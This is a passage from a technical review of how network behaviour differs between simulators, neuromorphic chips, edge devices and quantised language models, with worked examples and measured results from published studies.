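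The same check works for the weighted sums in a spiking network, but it cannot detect a spike with the wrong address, because both sides of the check would use the wrong input. Adding a parity bit to each address would reveal any single flipped bit. For permanent faults such as always-firing neurons, Spyrou and colleagues suggest replaying a small set of test inputs when the chip is idle. This would miss a brief fault between two tests. When any of these checks detects a fault, the device can repeat the calculation, reload its weights or switch to a safe mode. Engineers then need to verify that response as well as the network.

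## Measured differences between neuromorphic simulators and chips

Error correction and run-time checks help a neuromorphic chip work as designed, but even a fault-free chip may compute something different from the simulator in which engineers trained or verified its network. The spiking-network proofs described earlier all concern software models, so their value on a chip depends on how closely the chip matches its model.

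### How a rounding error becomes a different spike

A neuron with a leak factor of 0.9, a threshold of 2.71 and a constant input of 1 fires on the third step. Its potential is 1 after the first step, 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 after the second and 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71 after the third, which reaches the threshold.

Intel's Loihi chip stores leak factors as multiples of 1/4096. The multiple nearest to 0.9 is 3686/4096, or about 0.8999. With this value, the potential is only 2.7097 at the third step, and the neuron does not fire until the fourth.

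Suppose this neuron feeds a second neuron through a weight of 0.6. The second neuron has a leak factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, and it also receives a single spike from elsewhere at step 3, again with a weight of 0.6.

| Step | First neuron, exact leak | First neuron, stored leak | Second neuron, exact leak in the first | Second neuron, stored leak in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
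| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8999 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71, fires | 2.7097 | 1.2, fires | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.4385, fires | 0 | 0.9 |

With the exact leak factor, the two spikes reach the second neuron together and it fires. With the stored value, an error of 0.0003 in one potential makes them arrive one step apart. Half of the first spike's effect has leaked away by the time the second arrives, so the neuron never fires.

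The change of about 0.01% in the leak factor also lowers the first neuron's firing rate by a quarter. The neuron resets after each spike, so it fires every three steps with the exact leak factor and every four with the stored one. The threshold happens to make the neuron sensitive to this change; at 2.70, both versions would fire at the third step.

### One network on eleven platforms

A whole network may average out such errors or amplify them. Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation* with a shared file format that describes each neuron by a differential equation, which each platform converts into discrete steps. They ran three models on seven simulators and four digital chips. The chips were SpiNNaker2, Intel's Loihi 2, and SynSense's low-power Speck and Xylo. Some platforms supported only one or two of the models.

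Every platform that could run the simplest model, a single leaky neuron, produced the same number of spikes, mostly at the same time steps. The simulators Rockpool and Sinabs differed in timing because they compare the potential with the threshold before applying the leak, which brings the neuron closer to firing. Loihi 2 and Lava, Intel's software for programming and simulating it, produced every spike one step late because they check the threshold before adding the current step's input.

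The other two models were trained networks. A nine-layer convolutional network recognised digits recorded by an event camera. A small recurrent network, whose 38 or 40 hidden neurons feed back into each other, recognised seven Braille characters from a touch sensor. Pedersen and colleagues trained two versions of the recurrent network in the simulator snnTorch. After a neuron spikes, one version subtracts the threshold from its potential and the other resets the potential to zero. The table gives accuracy on test data, with a dash where there is no result.

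| Platform | Convolutional | Recurrent, subtracting | Recurrent, reset to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| snnTorch | 97.9% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Norse | 98.1% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Spyx | 97.1% | 92.1% | 84.3% |
| Nengo | 98.1% | 78.6% | 55.7% |
| Sinabs | 98.5% | – | – |
| Rockpool | – | 71.4% | – |
| Lava and Loihi 2 | 98.2% | – | 48.6% |
| SpiNNaker2 | 98.2% | 93.6% | 85.0% |
| Speck | 95.4% | – | – |
| Xylo | – | 85.7% | – |

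The convolutional network was almost equally accurate on every platform. Its prediction is the class whose output neuron fires most often, so a few early, late or missing spikes rarely change it. But the average firing rates in its first spiking layer on Sinabs, snnTorch and Speck differed from those on most other platforms.

The recurrent network fared much worse, with accuracy falling from 95.0% in snnTorch to 48.6% on Loihi 2. Its decision must therefore have changed for at least 46% of the test samples, on identical inputs. Lava, the chip's simulator, shares a row with Loihi 2 because, according to Pedersen and colleagues, the two agree bit for bit. Both computed a different function from the one trained in snnTorch, so a proof about the snnTorch version would be of little use on the chip.

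A network can also be more accurate on the chip than in simulation. The subtracting network was 14 percentage points more accurate on Xylo than in Rockpool's simulation, even though Rockpool is the software SynSense provides for Xylo. Small gaps mean little, however, because the test set may have been small. All the recurrent results are consistent with a test set of 140 samples, and if that was its size, SpiNNaker2's lead over snnTorch on the subtracting network comes from two samples.

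### Reset, discretisation, quantisation and timing

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the differences to how each platform implements the neuron, to quantisation and to chips that are not fully deterministic. They did not measure how much each factor contributes, but simple examples give a rough idea.

If a neuron with a threshold of 1 reaches 1.3, resetting it to zero discards the extra 0.3. Subtracting the threshold keeps the 0.3, so the neuron starts 30% of the way to the threshold for its next spike.

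Discretisation converts a neuron's differential equation into an update rule. If one time step is a tenth of the neuron's time constant, the simplest method gives a leak factor of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the exact solution for a neuron without input gives $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The difference is about 50 times Loihi's rounding error in the earlier example. SpiNNaker2's software offers both methods and rescales the threshold to match the one chosen. A verifier that modelled every bit of the weights but used the wrong leak formula would still be badly wrong.

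All four chips stored weights in 8 bits. Pedersen and colleagues rounded the weights only after training, so including the rounding in training might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Speck and SpiNNaker2 process events asynchronously, and their results can vary from run to run. Integer arithmetic doesn't prevent this, as the earlier example of a neuron receiving +10 and −5 showed.

Pedersen and colleagues state that Loihi 2's one-step delay matters only if the network uses the absolute timing of spikes. It could also matter in a recurrent network, where late feedback meets a later part of the input. *Brain-inspired spike-timing plasticity for reliable label-efficient event-camera vision* (2026) describes a related problem in a small network that its developers moved to Lava. In the original network, the winning neuron inhibits the others within the same step, which Lava's delayed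 feedback makes impossible. With inhibition between neurons switched off, the two versions' spike counts matched exactly. When the developers substituted a softer form of inhibition, the versions agreed on 42 of 47 test cases. The developers simulated Loihi 2's 8-bit precision in PyTorch and state that they did not measure it on the chip.

### Simulators that match the chip bit for bit

In *Brian2Loihi*, Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2021) showed that a simulator can match a chip exactly. They rebuilt the arithmetic of the first Loihi chip inside Brian, a widely used simulator of spiking networks, which meant reproducing the chip's order of operations and rounding as well as the neuron's equation. For example, when a potential of 1,000 decays with a leak factor of 3686/4096, it should fall by 410/4096 of its value, or about 100.1. The chip rounds this amount away from zero to 101, which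 leaves 899. An emulator that dropped the fraction would get 900. Loihi also fires only when the potential exceeds the threshold, so a neuron that lands exactly on it stays silent.

Michaelis and colleagues tested the emulator on a recurrent network of 500 neurons with random input. Every spike matched those on the Loihi chip over 100,000 time steps. The results differed only when the network learned while running, because Loihi rounds learned weights up or down at random. Individual weights drifted apart, but their statistics stayed similar.

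If an emulator is bit-exact and the chip is deterministic, the two compute the same function, so a proof about one also holds for the other without an error bound. However, the proof must cover the emulator's integer arithmetic, which most solver work on spiking networks doesn't model. Bit-level methods for quantised networks would be a better starting point.

Some chips use arithmetic that suits such methods. Xylo applies leak with a bit shift instead of multiplying by a leak factor. To reduce a potential of 100 by a sixteenth, it shifts the number right by four bits, which gives 6, and subtracts that to leave 94. If the shift gives zero, the chip subtracts 1 so that the potential still decays. Rockpool includes a bit-accurate simulation of Xylo as well as a floating-point one. IBM designed TrueNorth to match its software simulator, Compass, spike for spike.

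Even if one simulator matches a chip, other simulators of the same chip may not. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) describes a network that removes noise from speech, which its developers ran first in their own integer simulation and then on Loihi 2. The sound quality dropped further on the chip. They suspect the cause is small differences in integer arithmetic where the chip merges several operations. They also identified a definite mismatch, which is that the simulation clamps an overflowing value at the limit while Loihi 2 wraps it round. The network is a conventional recurrent one, but in a spiking network, a membrane potential that wrapped round in the same way would go from well above the threshold to far below it.

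Random tests can miss errors in how an emulator handles overflow. A network could run for 100,000 steps without any potential reaching the limit of its register, so an emulator that handled overflow wrongly would pass. An engineer who relies on an emulator should test it at these limits or prove that no potential can reach them. Loihi 2 needs particular care because users can write their own neuron programs, and each new program needs its own exact model.

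### Simulators that only approximate the chip

Most comparisons between simulators and chips don't try to match individual spikes. In 2018, *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* compared the first-generation SpiNNaker with NEST, a simulator that uses 64-bit floating point. The test network models a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. SpiNNaker stores each weight in 16 bits and has to leave room for large sums, so a weight of 0.0878 became either 0.0869 or 0.0859, an error of 1% or 2%. In single-neuron tests, spikes came slightly earlier than in a near-exact solution.

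The network as a whole behaved very similarly on both platforms. The distributions of firing rates, spike regularity and correlations between neurons differed about as much as they do between two NEST runs with different random seeds. That is good enough for neuroscience, where the exact wiring and input are random anyway, but it doesn't help prove that a particular output neuron stays silent.

In the comparison, SpiNNaker also lost some spikes at first because too many processors sent them at the same moment, a problem that no rounding model would cover. The researchers spread the traffic out and ran the neural network at a twentieth of real time, and no more spikes were lost. Anyone writing a proof for such a chip has to assume that the chip delivers every spike, and the engineer has to make sure that it does at the speed of the actual application.

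In another comparison from 2018, *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, researchers moved a published network from a C program to SpiNNaker and found that the two versions had visibly different firing rates and correlations. The main causes were the method for solving the neuron's equations, the detection of spikes and SpiNNaker's fixed-point arithmetic. The C program also had numerical problems, because its coarse time step meant that a potential could overshoot the 30-millivolt threshold by two orders of magnitude. The two versions needed three rounds of corrections to reach acceptable statistical agreement. In the companion study, *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, the researchers explain that they did not expect the spikes to match one by one, and show that two networks can agree on one statistic and differ on a simpler one.

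In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications*, Shoesmith, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent spiking networks to recognise spoken words on a graphics card and then moved them to Loihi 2. Rounding the weights to 8 bits had no significant effect on accuracy, either in Lava's fixed-point simulation or on the chip. This is more encouraging than the Braille network result, and it shows that careful conversion can preserve a recurrent network's accuracy. But Shoesmith and colleagues averaged the simulated results over five trained models and ran only one on the chip. They also compared only accuracies, not individual decisions, and two versions of a network that are each 90% accurate could still disagree on up to 20% of the inputs.

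In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the whole fruit-fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 Loihi 2 chips and compared it with a simulation in Brian 2. Because the input spikes were random, they compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs. Most neurons fired at similar rates on both, but some fired more often on the chips and a cluster of very active ones fired less often.

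Wang and colleagues made two main approximations. The original weights ranged from −2,405 to 1,897, but the chip version used 9 bits per weight, so they capped the weights at −256 and 255. This changed 1,091 weights, or 0.007%. They also simplified how external input reaches a neuron. To test whether these changes explained the differences, they added them to an ordinary simulator, first separately and then together. The caps reproduced the excess firing in some neurons, and the simplified input reproduced the reduced firing in others. With both changes, the simulator's average rates matched the chip's.

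Correcting the simulator is a sensible way to prepare for verification, because a proof about the corrected simulator would concern a network much closer to the one on the chip. It still wouldn't be a proof about the chip, since individual spikes can differ even when average rates match. The result also shows that altering a tiny share of the weights can have visible effects.

In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) made a similar comparison for the 302 neurons of a roundworm. They automatically translated an existing model into components that Loihi 2 supports and used NEURON, a standard neuroscience simulator, as the reference. They measured the similarity of the spike trains and of the membrane voltages separately. Only the spikes have to agree when checking a rule about output spikes, but a proof method that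 tracks the range of each membrane voltage also depends on the voltages.

### Error bounds at a firing threshold

For a simulator that is only approximate, an engineer might try the margin rule from the quantised networks, which requires a bound on how far the two outputs can differ. The bound is easy to compute as long as both versions fire at the same steps. Let $e_t$ be the largest possible difference between the two potentials at step $t$, $\beta$ the leak factor and $\delta$ the largest new error in one step. If the potentials start out equal, then

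$$e_{t+1} \le \beta e_t + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t \le \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}.$$

In the first example, the stored leak factor adds an error of at most 0.00026 per step. Because the leak makes old errors fade, the difference can never exceed about 0.0026.

When a potential comes within 0.0026 of the threshold, one version may fire and reset to zero while the other does not fire and stays at almost 2.71. The difference between them then grows by a factor of about a thousand, and the next layer receives a spike in only one version. A bound on the final output has to allow for this and all its later effects at every neuron that comes close to its threshold. After a few layers, the bound is likely to be too wide to prove anything.

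Potentials this close to the threshold are common in all but very small networks. For a single input, a network of 1,000 neurons run for 100 steps compares a potential with a threshold 100,000 times. If the potentials were spread evenly over a range of 3, about 180 would fall within 0.0026 of the threshold. A robustness proof covers a whole region of inputs, which makes such potentials even harder to avoid.

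It would work better to put the error bound inside the solver. In an exact encoding, the spike $a_t$ is 1 if the potential $u_t$ is at least $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. A more cautious encoding uses

$$a_t = 1 \Rightarrow u_t \ge \theta - e, \qquad a_t = 0 \Rightarrow u_t < \theta + e.$$

When a potential is within $e$ of the threshold, the solver has to check both outcomes, a spike and no spike. Whatever spikes the chip produces, one of the checked runs has the same spikes. Resets happen at the same steps in that run and on the chip, so the potentials never differ by more than $e$, and a rule that holds for every run in the encoding also holds for the chip. In the first example, the solver would check runs with a first spike at step 3 or step 4, which covers both the exact and the stored leak factor.

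This method leaves more spikes undecided, which gives the solver more cases to check. It also needs a trustworthy value for $e$ that includes rounding in both the weights and the leak. The method can absorb only small errors. Capping a weight of 1,897 at 255, for example, changes it by 1,642, so an engineer should build the cap into the model, along with any one-step delay or different reset rule. None of the spiking verifiers described earlier seems to use this kind of encoding.

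### Mismatch, calibration and drift in analogue chips

No simulator of a mixed-signal chip can be bit-exact, partly because of device mismatch, the small manufacturing differences between transistors of the same design. *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (2024) describes how researchers calibrated a simulator against such a chip. They adjusted its settings until one simulated neuron closely followed one neuron on the chip, and the chip's other neurons stayed within 20% of it. Networks trained in the simulator gave similar results on the chip, but the researchers did not calibrate every neuron.

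A range of 20% is much larger than the rounding errors of digital chips. If it applied to the threshold in the first example, the threshold could lie between 2.17 and 3.25, and the first spike could come at step 3 or step 4 depending on the neuron. A verifier could cover that range by treating the threshold as another unknown, but it would have to do so for every neuron at once. Mismatch is fixed for each neuron, so measuring each one would narrow the ranges. Electrical noise changes from run to run, so measurement can only describe how large it tends to be.

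Engineers often deal with mismatch by training the network on the chip. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes an experiment on the first-generation BrainScaleS system, which fills an entire silicon wafer with analogue neurons. Researchers trained a conventional network to classify handwritten digits, converted it to spikes and loaded it onto the wafer. They then recorded the hardware's spikes and used them to adjust the weights on an ordinary computer. Final accuracy was 95%, compared with 97% for the conventional network.

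This kind of training improves accuracy but makes verification harder. The adjusted weights compensate for the quirks of one wafer, so a proof about the original network no longer applies, and a second wafer would need different weights and a new proof.

Calibration may also hold only within a limited operating range. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports that a network on the same type of wafer fired much as it did in simulation until average rates rose above 50 spikes per second. Above that rate, the circuits that receive spikes saturated, an effect the simulation did not include. Such rates are implausibly high for the biological network in the experiment, but an engineer with a different application would have to show that the network's average rate stays below that limit.

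Analogue in-memory chips have a further problem. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell and multiply by letting current flow through it. In phase-change memory, a common type, the conductance $G$ falls slowly after programming, roughly as

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, a weight of 1, measured one second after programming, falls to about 0.57 after a day. If the constant input in the first example passed through such a weight, the first spike would move from step 3 to step 7. A chip can compensate for the average loss by scaling up its outputs, but $\nu$ varies between cells. After a day, a cell with $\nu = 0.04$ still has 63% of its conductance, while one with $\nu = 0.06$ has 51%. A proof would therefore need a range of values for each weight and an expiry date, after which the engineer must reprogram the cells.

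When noise has no firm limit, even wide ranges can't guarantee anything, and the best available claim is statistical. If a chip completes $n$ independent runs without breaking a rule, the probability of a violation is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, that bound is about one in a thousand. The claim applies only to the tested chip, at its current age and temperature, and to inputs drawn the same way as in the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst input, and 3,000 runs on one chip are weak evidence of how other chips of the same design will behave.

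### What a proof about a simulator is worth on the chip

The measured cases fall into three groups:

| Simulator and chip | Examples | Value of a proof about the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact simulator, deterministic chip | Loihi with Michaelis and colleagues' emulator and learning switched off; Loihi 2 with Lava in Pedersen and colleagues' tests | Carries over unchanged |
| Approximate simulator, digital chip | SpiNNaker with NEST; Loihi 2 with Brian 2 or snnTorch | Carries over only if the proof allows for a known error bound |
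| Analogue or noisy chip | BrainScaleS wafers; mixed-signal chips calibrated on one neuron | Supports a statistical claim about the chips and conditions measured |

Speck and SpiNNaker2 don't fit exactly into any row because they are digital, but the order of events can vary. A verifier could in principle guarantee safety by covering every possible order, but the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of events. Otherwise, an engineer has to treat both as noisy chips.

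No published study seems to have proved a property of a spiking network and then checked whether the result held on a neuromorphic chip. The solver studies described earlier report only software results, and the chip studies compare accuracies, firing rates or spikes on sample inputs. Someone may have run this check in work on a particular chip without highlighting it.

An engineer could do a basic check quickly by running Seong and colleagues' enumeration directly on a deterministic chip. Allowing one spike to shift takes at most 1,568 runs per image. Shoesmith and colleagues measured 2.37 milliseconds per spoken word for a network with 512 hidden neurons on Loihi 2. At that speed, the runs would take about four seconds, and the 1.23 million runs for two shifted spikes would take about 49 minutes. Loading each new input would add time, because the measurements repeated a single input already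 in the chip's memory.

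## Measured differences between a tested model and its edge deployment

Conventional networks can also change during deployment. Engineers usually train them in floating point on graphics cards, then process them with several programs before deploying them on a phone, a car's computer or a microcontroller. Each program should leave the network's function almost unchanged, but hardly anyone proves that it does. Most of the evidence comes from running different versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

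### From training to the device

Developers often have to quantise a network to fit it into a device's memory. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give the example of a typical microcontroller with at most 2 megabytes of permanent memory. A network with a million weights takes up 4 megabytes in 32-bit floating point but 1 megabyte in 8-bit integers.

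A converter rewrites the network in the format the device's software reads, but the training library and the device's library may define the same layer differently. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row of four pixels, a, b, c and d. If the training library adds a zero at each end of the row, the filter reads 0, a, b and then b, c, d. If the device's library adds one zero at the far end, the filter reads a, b, c and then c, d, 0. Both versions produce two numbers, so nothing crashes, but the device computes them from the wrong pixels.

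The software may then merge neighbouring operations to save time, a step called operator fusion. Suppose a quantised network multiplies 5 by 0.5 and then by 1.5, rounding to the nearest whole number after each step, with halves rounded up. The first step gives 2.5, which rounds to 3, and the second multiplies that 3 by 1.5 to give 4.5, which rounds to 5. A fused version multiplies 5 by 0.75 in one step, gets 3.75 and rounds it to 4.

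Next, a compiler produces instructions for the particular chip. The dissertation *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024) describes how compilers reshape arrays to fit an accelerator's size limits and rewrite operations as ones the accelerator supports.

The accelerator's driver, the program other software uses to control it, can also affect the result. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's account of Android's interface for neural networks, reports that even integer results could differ between drivers. To replay a car's decisions exactly for an audit, a carmaker would therefore have to keep track of every version of the driver software.

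Before a photo reaches the model, a phone's image signal processor corrects colours and removes noise, and another program compresses the photo. Robustness proofs normally start from the processed picture, so they don't cover these steps.

### Five phones in front of one screen

For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. The phones photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. The researchers then ran one classifier, with the same weights, on all the photos.

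Accuracy was similar for every phone, at 59% to 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photo and clearly wrong on another's. Cidon and colleagues call such pictures unstable. They didn't count pictures that the classifier got wrong on every phone, even if the wrong answers differed.

To find the cause, they varied one step at a time:

| What varied | Accuracy | Unstable pictures |
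|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Image-processing software | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Phone, given the same image files | – | 0.64% |

The third row compares two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, because phones don't give full access to their image processors. It is only a rough estimate of how much real phones differ. Accuracy was 4.8 points higher with ImageMagick, but the choice of program affected more pictures than that difference suggests. The model classified about 9.5% of the pictures correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.7% only with Photoshop.

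The last row comes from a separate test on five other phones. Two of them gave matching results that differed slightly from those of the other three. Cidon and colleagues traced the differences to how the phones decoded JPEG files, and the differences disappeared with PNG files. The processors' arithmetic therefore caused no measurable instability, at least for this classifier on these phones.

Even a single phone can produce inconsistent answers. The classifier labelled one photo of a water bottle "bubble", then correctly labelled a second photo "water bottle", although the photos were taken about a second apart and nobody had touched the phone. Some pixels in the two photos differed by more than 5%, or about 13 of 256 brightness levels. Most of the robustness proofs described earlier allow changes of only one to four levels, so such a proof for one photo wouldn't cover the other.

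Training can reduce this instability. After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos, about 7% of pictures were still unstable between a Samsung phone and an iPhone. Adding iPhone photos and penalising the network for responding differently to the two versions lowered this to 3.9%. Random changes to colour, contrast and compression worked almost as well, at 4.5%, without photos from a second phone. Starting from raw camera data helped less, with an average relative reduction of 11.5%.

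### Numerical differences between processors

Cidon and colleagues tested few processors, whereas *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) covers 75 hardware configurations, mostly in data centres. Even with the same network and software, a single input produced up to 26 different sets of output scores.

On ordinary processors, the differences came mainly from how many values one instruction handles at once. A processor that adds numbers in groups of eight forms different partial sums from one that adds them in groups of four, so it rounds differently. Using more cores sometimes removed the differences, because each core then had too little work to fill the widest instructions and different processors used the same narrower ones.

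Ordinary processors always gave the same output when they repeated a calculation, but 39 of 99 outputs on graphics cards varied between runs. The software times several convolution routines before the first calculation and chooses the fastest, so the choice can depend on how busy the machine is. In 33 runs on the same input, one graphics card used six combinations of routines and produced four different outputs.

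These differences rarely changed a decision. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, one input scored 0.98742348 for "shirt" on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. Another input, almost exactly on the boundary between "shirt" and "coat", was classified as "shirt" on the Intel processors and "coat" on the AMD processor. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes specially made inputs that a network classifies differently depending on the maths library.

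For ordinary photos, the camera and its software seem to cause far more disagreement between phones than rounding in the processor does. A proof that accounted for every floating-point rounding error would still not cover the largest measured source of that disagreement.

### Software bugs and accelerator checks

Rounding differences are normal in computer arithmetic, but the software that deploys a network can also contain mistakes. *Scalpel* (2025) presents a tool that tests deep-learning software for cars by assembling new networks from existing components. The tool found 16 crashes, four of them caused by faulty optimisation. It also found inconsistent outputs and undefined numerical results, which are harder to notice than crashes. Their causes included mismatched parameters after conversion and flawed quantisation.

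*Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. In 43.8% of cases, the text looked normal but benchmark scores fell. Only about 19.4% of the errors came purely from floating-point rounding. The rest came from the framework, the model's code or the low-level routines, so an allowance for rounding like Murray's would not have covered them. Users reported these errors in programs used mainly on servers, so the percentages may differ on phones.

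Hardware designers look for similar mistakes before they manufacture a chip. According to the dissertation on compiler backends, these checks are validation rather than proof, and they often account for most of the cost of a new hardware design. Designers may compare a software model of an accelerator with a simulation of its circuits. They may also run a complete application that sends some of its work to the simulated accelerator, to see whether small errors in separate operations add up to a wrong decision.

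*Harnessing Hardware Acceleration in High-Energy Physics through High-Level Synthesis Techniques* (2025) describes this process for an accelerator that reconstructs particle tracks. The developers generated test inputs from a software emulator, compared the simulated design with the emulator bit by bit, and then tested the hardware. They accepted outputs within 5% of the software's results. That tolerance would be too loose for a classifier that scores two classes at 0.51 and 0.49, because lowering the first score by 5% reverses the decision.

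### Refusal after quantisation

Language models can magnify small differences because they use each word they generate as input for the next. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same model can answer even a short question differently on different inference systems. Quantisation causes far larger numerical changes than adding numbers in a different order, and most chat models on phones and laptops are copies quantised to 4 bits. Nobody can yet prove that such a copy refuses dangerous requests, so researchers count how often it does.

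Some quantised copies of a model behave almost exactly like the original. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), who compared how different quantisation methods affect a model's safety and reliability, had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of them at full precision and 7.8% after 4-bit quantisation with a method called QUIK. But with the 2-bit method QUIP#, the rate was 13.5%, and another 6.3% of answers were gibberish or repetition.

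The safest quantization method depended on the model. An automatic judge rated 93.3% of Llama's answers safe with QUIK and 89.5% with AWQ, another 4-bit method. On Mistral 7B, AWQ did better, with 83.1% to QUIK's 76.4%. Using fewer bits did not always make a model less safe. A 2-bit version of Llama made with AQLM scored 89.0%, while the 4-bit QUIP# version scored 84.4%.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger changes in 45 quantised versions of six models. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate, as labelled by a judge model. The last column counts versions whose output quality stayed steady or improved while refusals fell by at least ten percentage points on the study's direct refusal test. Names starting with Q are formats for llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, and the digit gives the approximate number of bits.

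| Format | Versions | Largest change in refusal | Good quality, far fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0 | 16 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 points | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 points | 4 |

The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate on the direct test fell by 68 points while its main quality score rose by 8.5 points. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved it.

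The effect of compression on safety may depend on model size. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantisation raised harmful compliance by 3.0 to 4.4 points in a model with seven billion parameters, but slightly lowered it in one with 13 billion. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that small models also refused less often when developers removed some of their weights. The loss varied by model, and Gemma 2 2B lost at most 2% of its refusals even with a fifth of its weights removed.

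### Language, sampling and judges

A test in English can miss a change that appears in other languages. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, gave three models harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The percentages below are the share of replies that were safe.

| Model and language | Full precision | LLM.int8(), 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
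|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, English | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 |
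| Qwen 2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 81.8 | 77.6 | 72.3 |

GPTQ hardly changed Qwen's results in English but lowered them by nine points in Arabic. The researchers put nonsensical replies in a separate category, so a reply that wasn't counted as safe was not necessarily harmful.

Other automatic judges didn't make that distinction. Another method, SmoothQuant, damaged Gemma so badly that it produced only invalid or irrelevant text, but the judges labeled 100% of its replies on two English tests as harmful.

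Sampling settings can have a larger effect than quantisation. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Llama 2 7B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests, and with 29.8% when its word choice was more random. With the same more random word choice, the model complied with 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ quantisation. The sampling change therefore added 29.5 percentage points and quantisation added 12.6.

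Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that retrain the model as part of quantisation. Even with harmless training data, compliance rose from 0.3% to between 17% and 42% at 4 bits. With ten harmful examples, it exceeded 70%. The 8-bit versions complied only slightly less often, which suggests that retraining caused most of the increase.

### Whether the number of bits explains the change

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tried to separate the effect of quantisation from the effect of any change to the weights. The experiment compared three models, each with three to four billion parameters, with their quantised versions on the same prompts.

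In one test, even 8-bit quantisation changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but roughly as many replies changed from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. A few changed verdicts therefore don't show that quantisation has made a model less safe. To show that, the overall rate of harmful replies would have to rise by more than these fluctuations would explain.

Two 4-bit versions passed that threshold, in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get round its refusals, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so better recognition of harm doesn't fully explain the drop. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either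 test.

Kaya then altered the original weights by the same amount as quantisation had, but in different patterns. If quantisation turns a weight of 0.37 into 0.40, the error is 0.03, and a mirror-image version reverses the error and stores 0.34. Versions with shuffled or random errors changed behaviour by several points in either direction, but these changes averaged close to zero. The mirror-image versions tended to shift behaviour in the opposite direction from the real quantised versions, though neither shift was significant by itself. Doubling the real error made both shifts larger.

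The direction of the change therefore seems to depend largely on the particular rounding errors. The number of bits didn't predict it, and neither did a standard check of how well the model predicts ordinary text. A version of Llama with half the usual error scored almost the same on that check, but its compliance rate was 5.8 percentage points lower.

Knowing the quantisation method isn't enough to predict how a model's refusal rate will change. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 22.7 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ version showed no significant change. The two studies used different prompts and conversion software, so these results don't contradict each other. In both studies, Q4_K_M changed refusal rates little on average, although Kadadekar rejected one of six Q4_K_M versions after further checks.

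### Truthfulness after quantisation

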